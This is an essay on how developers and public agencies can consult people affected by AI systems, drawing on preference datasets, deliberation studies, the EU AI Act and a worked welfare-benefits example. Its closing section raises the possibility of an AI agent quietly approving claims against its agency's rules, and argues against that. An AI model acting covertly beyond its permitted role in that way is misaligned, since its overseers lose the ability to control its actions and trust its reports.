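Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, usually after pooling the ratings, which hides who preferred what. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, keeps that information. It links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to the backgrounds and stated views of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, so developers can see whose preferences an average would override. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a later study by Zhang and colleagues that was ten times as large and used representative samples from five countries. They found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did.

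*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) replaces raters who happened to sign up with a panel drawn by lottery, using quotas to match the population. According to the paper, quotas are imperfect proxies for values and may miss important viewpoints. They are even worse proxies for having been harmed, since a rater's age, sex and country do not show whether a benefits system ever refused her claim.

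### Deliberation and mass interviews

In a study published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system to mediate political discussions among people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted which one the members would like best, and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms. But the participants were debating public policy, and the researchers did not use their conclusions to change a model.

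*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Recruiting a representative assembly would be hard. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some of the teams OpenAI funded found people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. Most of the teams had serious trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology.

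AI systems can also interview far more people than human researchers could. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people were interviewed in one week, and compares this with the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of some 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies about genocide. The two are comparable only in size, because the archive collected testimony about a grave wrong, while Anthropic asked its own customers about AI through its own product. People who had never used Claude could not take part, even if they had lost a job offer because of another company's AI system.

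Anthropic's later survey did include people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices for ensuring that AI benefits humanity. YouGov asked people which of 20 possible harms worried them, rather than what had happened to them. Anthropic does not name any change to Claude that resulted from the survey.

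### Impact assessments in the European Union

The law can regulate the agencies and companies that use AI systems on people, as well as those that build them. The EU's AI Act, in *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024, reprinted by Springlex), requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how people can complain. A system that judges eligibility for public benefits generally counts as high-risk.

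No agency has to do this assessment yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended act, still lists the assessment as a duty of public bodies.

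Even then, an agency may be able to comply without talking to any claimants. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, says only that agencies "could involve" representatives of the groups a system is likely to affect. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls such involvement essential and asked the Commission to consult these institutions and others about the questionnaire agencies will fill in.

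### A procedure for a benefits office

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to read disability claims and recommend whether to pay them, and its caseworkers nearly always follow the recommendation. The claim form asks how far the claimant can walk. A woman with multiple sclerosis answers that she can walk 200 metres on a good day and cannot get out of bed on a bad one. The system records 200 metres and recommends refusal. The agency could discover the problem in seven steps:

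1. Identify the people the system affects.
2. Ask them through people they trust.
3. Protect them from retaliation.
4. Keep their own words.
5. Weigh and corroborate what they say.
6. Answer them.
7. Allow appeals.

The agency's files list the people it refused and those who gave up halfway through the form, but not the people who never applied because a neighbour had been refused, or the carers and children who depended on the money. Advice centres and food banks may know some of these missing people.

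Claimants may not want to talk to the agency that refused them, just as many people sterilised in Sweden distrusted the health board that had approved the operations. The agency should therefore pay disability organisations and advice centres to interview them by phone, in person or in sign language. It should use several organisations, because each has its own members and interests. Claimants should also help write the questions, because interviewers might otherwise just repeat ones they have already answered, such as how far they can walk.

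A claimant may fear that if she complains, the agency will review her payments. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was automated but far simpler than an AI system, shows that this fear is reasonable. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to wrongly demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. When some of them complained in the press in 2017, the responsible minister discouraged criticism by using recipients' information in the media, which a royal commission later called an abuse of power. An independent body should hold the names of people who testify, and the law should forbid the agency to use their interviews when it decides their claims.

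With the claimant's permission, the interviewer should record what she says in her own language and store any translation or summary beside it. A summary alone might read "mobility: 200 metres" and repeat the original mistake. She should be able to correct or withdraw the record.

Suppose 40 people with conditions that come and go report the same problem. If they all copied one template, their reports may be little more evidence than a single report. The agency can check the complaint independently by drawing 200 refusals at random from people with such conditions and 200 from everyone else, then having assessors interview each person without seeing the system's recommendation. If the assessors would have paid 60 people in the first group (30 per cent) and 16 in the second (8 per cent), the complaint about the system is correct, even if some of the 40 got details of their own cases wrong.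 The sample would also include people who were too ill or frightened to complain.

The agency could also submit the same claim in different wording, as researchers did with dialects and doctors' notes, to see whether the recommendation changes. To check for bias against particular groups, it may need data on ethnicity or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act so that agencies using AI systems, too, may use such data to find and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

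The agency should then tell each witness what it found, what it will change, and what it won't change and why. It might change the form to ask how many days a month a person can't walk. Before using the new question, it should do the check that OpenAI left out and ask the witnesses whether the question lets them say what they meant.

Anyone the agency refuses should be able to appeal to a person who took no part in the decision and can reverse it. But an appeal corrects only one case and, judging by the sample, about 30 per cent of refusals in the first group were wrong. The agency should therefore reopen all the refusals in that group, including those of people who never appealed.

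### Three objections to consultation

An agency can listen carefully to people and still treat them as data. According to Altanian and El Kassar, Dina Townsend and Leo Townsend make this objection to Indigenous peoples' right to consultation under the Inter-American human rights system. The system's court took what the Sarayaku said about their land as evidence of their culture, so an oil company could consult them and still ignore their account of what drilling would do. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it filed the woman's statement under "claimant experience" and let others decide what her illness does to her.

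One remedy is to give claimants some power over the result. Beltoft and colleagues use a scale devised by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning. It runs from participation staged to justify a decision already made, through consultation that nobody has to act on, to real control. Claimants could hold seats on the board that decides whether the agency keeps the system. Without such power, consultation may only make a bad system look respectable. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) gives the example of the algorithm that graded British school leavers during the Covid-19 pandemic. It marked down students from poorer schools, and its defenders called it fair and objective until widespread protests forced them to acknowledge the problem.

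Being consulted is also work for people who may be ill and have already explained themselves to a doctor, a caseworker and perhaps a tribunal. Describing a painful experience can harm them, as the trial in Sierra Leone found. The agency should first read past complaints and appeals, ask people only about what those records don't cover, and pay them for their time. This would reduce the burden but not remove it, and some people will reasonably decline.

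Finally, someone could flood the agency with false reports, which language models have made very easy to write. Beltoft and colleagues simulated such an attack on their own procedure. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. Real attackers may be more inventive than simulated ones. The result also depends on an honest committee, and anyone who could take over the committee would not need false reports.

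For the benefits agency, the random sample is a better defence against invented complaints, since even a thousand of them would not change what the assessors find in it. The independent body can also check that each complainant made a claim, without giving her name to the agency. If some people are too frightened to agree even to that, their anonymous reports can still be a reason to investigate, but the agency should not count each report as coming from a separate witness.

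### What an AI agent can do itself

The simplest improvement is for the system to ask the claimant a question before recommending refusal. If it had asked the woman how often she has bad days, her claim might not have gone wrong. An AI agent could also interview claimants in their own languages, keep the transcripts, and detect that 40 people were describing the same problem.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set three conditions for relying on such a system's output. The system must make its limits clear, let people inspect and challenge what it produces, and treat both users and affected communities as people who know things. To meet the first condition, the system should explain what to do about the particular doubt, not just warn that it may be wrong, and it should not drop the warning when a user presses for a firm answer. In this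 case, it could tell the caseworker that the form leaves unclear how often the woman can walk, and that someone should ask her. The framework mostly concerns the person who reads the output, which a claimant may never see. She would need the agency to show her the recommendation and the reasons for it.

An agent should not promise a witness confidentiality if the agency can read its logs. It also should not have the final say on complaints about its own recommendations, because it may underestimate some speakers' credibility without noticing. If it finds a pattern of wrongful refusals, it should report the pattern rather than quietly approve claims in violation of the agency's rules. Only human institutions can outlaw retaliation, overturn a refusal on appeal or order the agency to stop using the system. The agent's reports should go to the independent body and the agency at the same time,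 so that the agency cannot choose which evidence against it to pass on.
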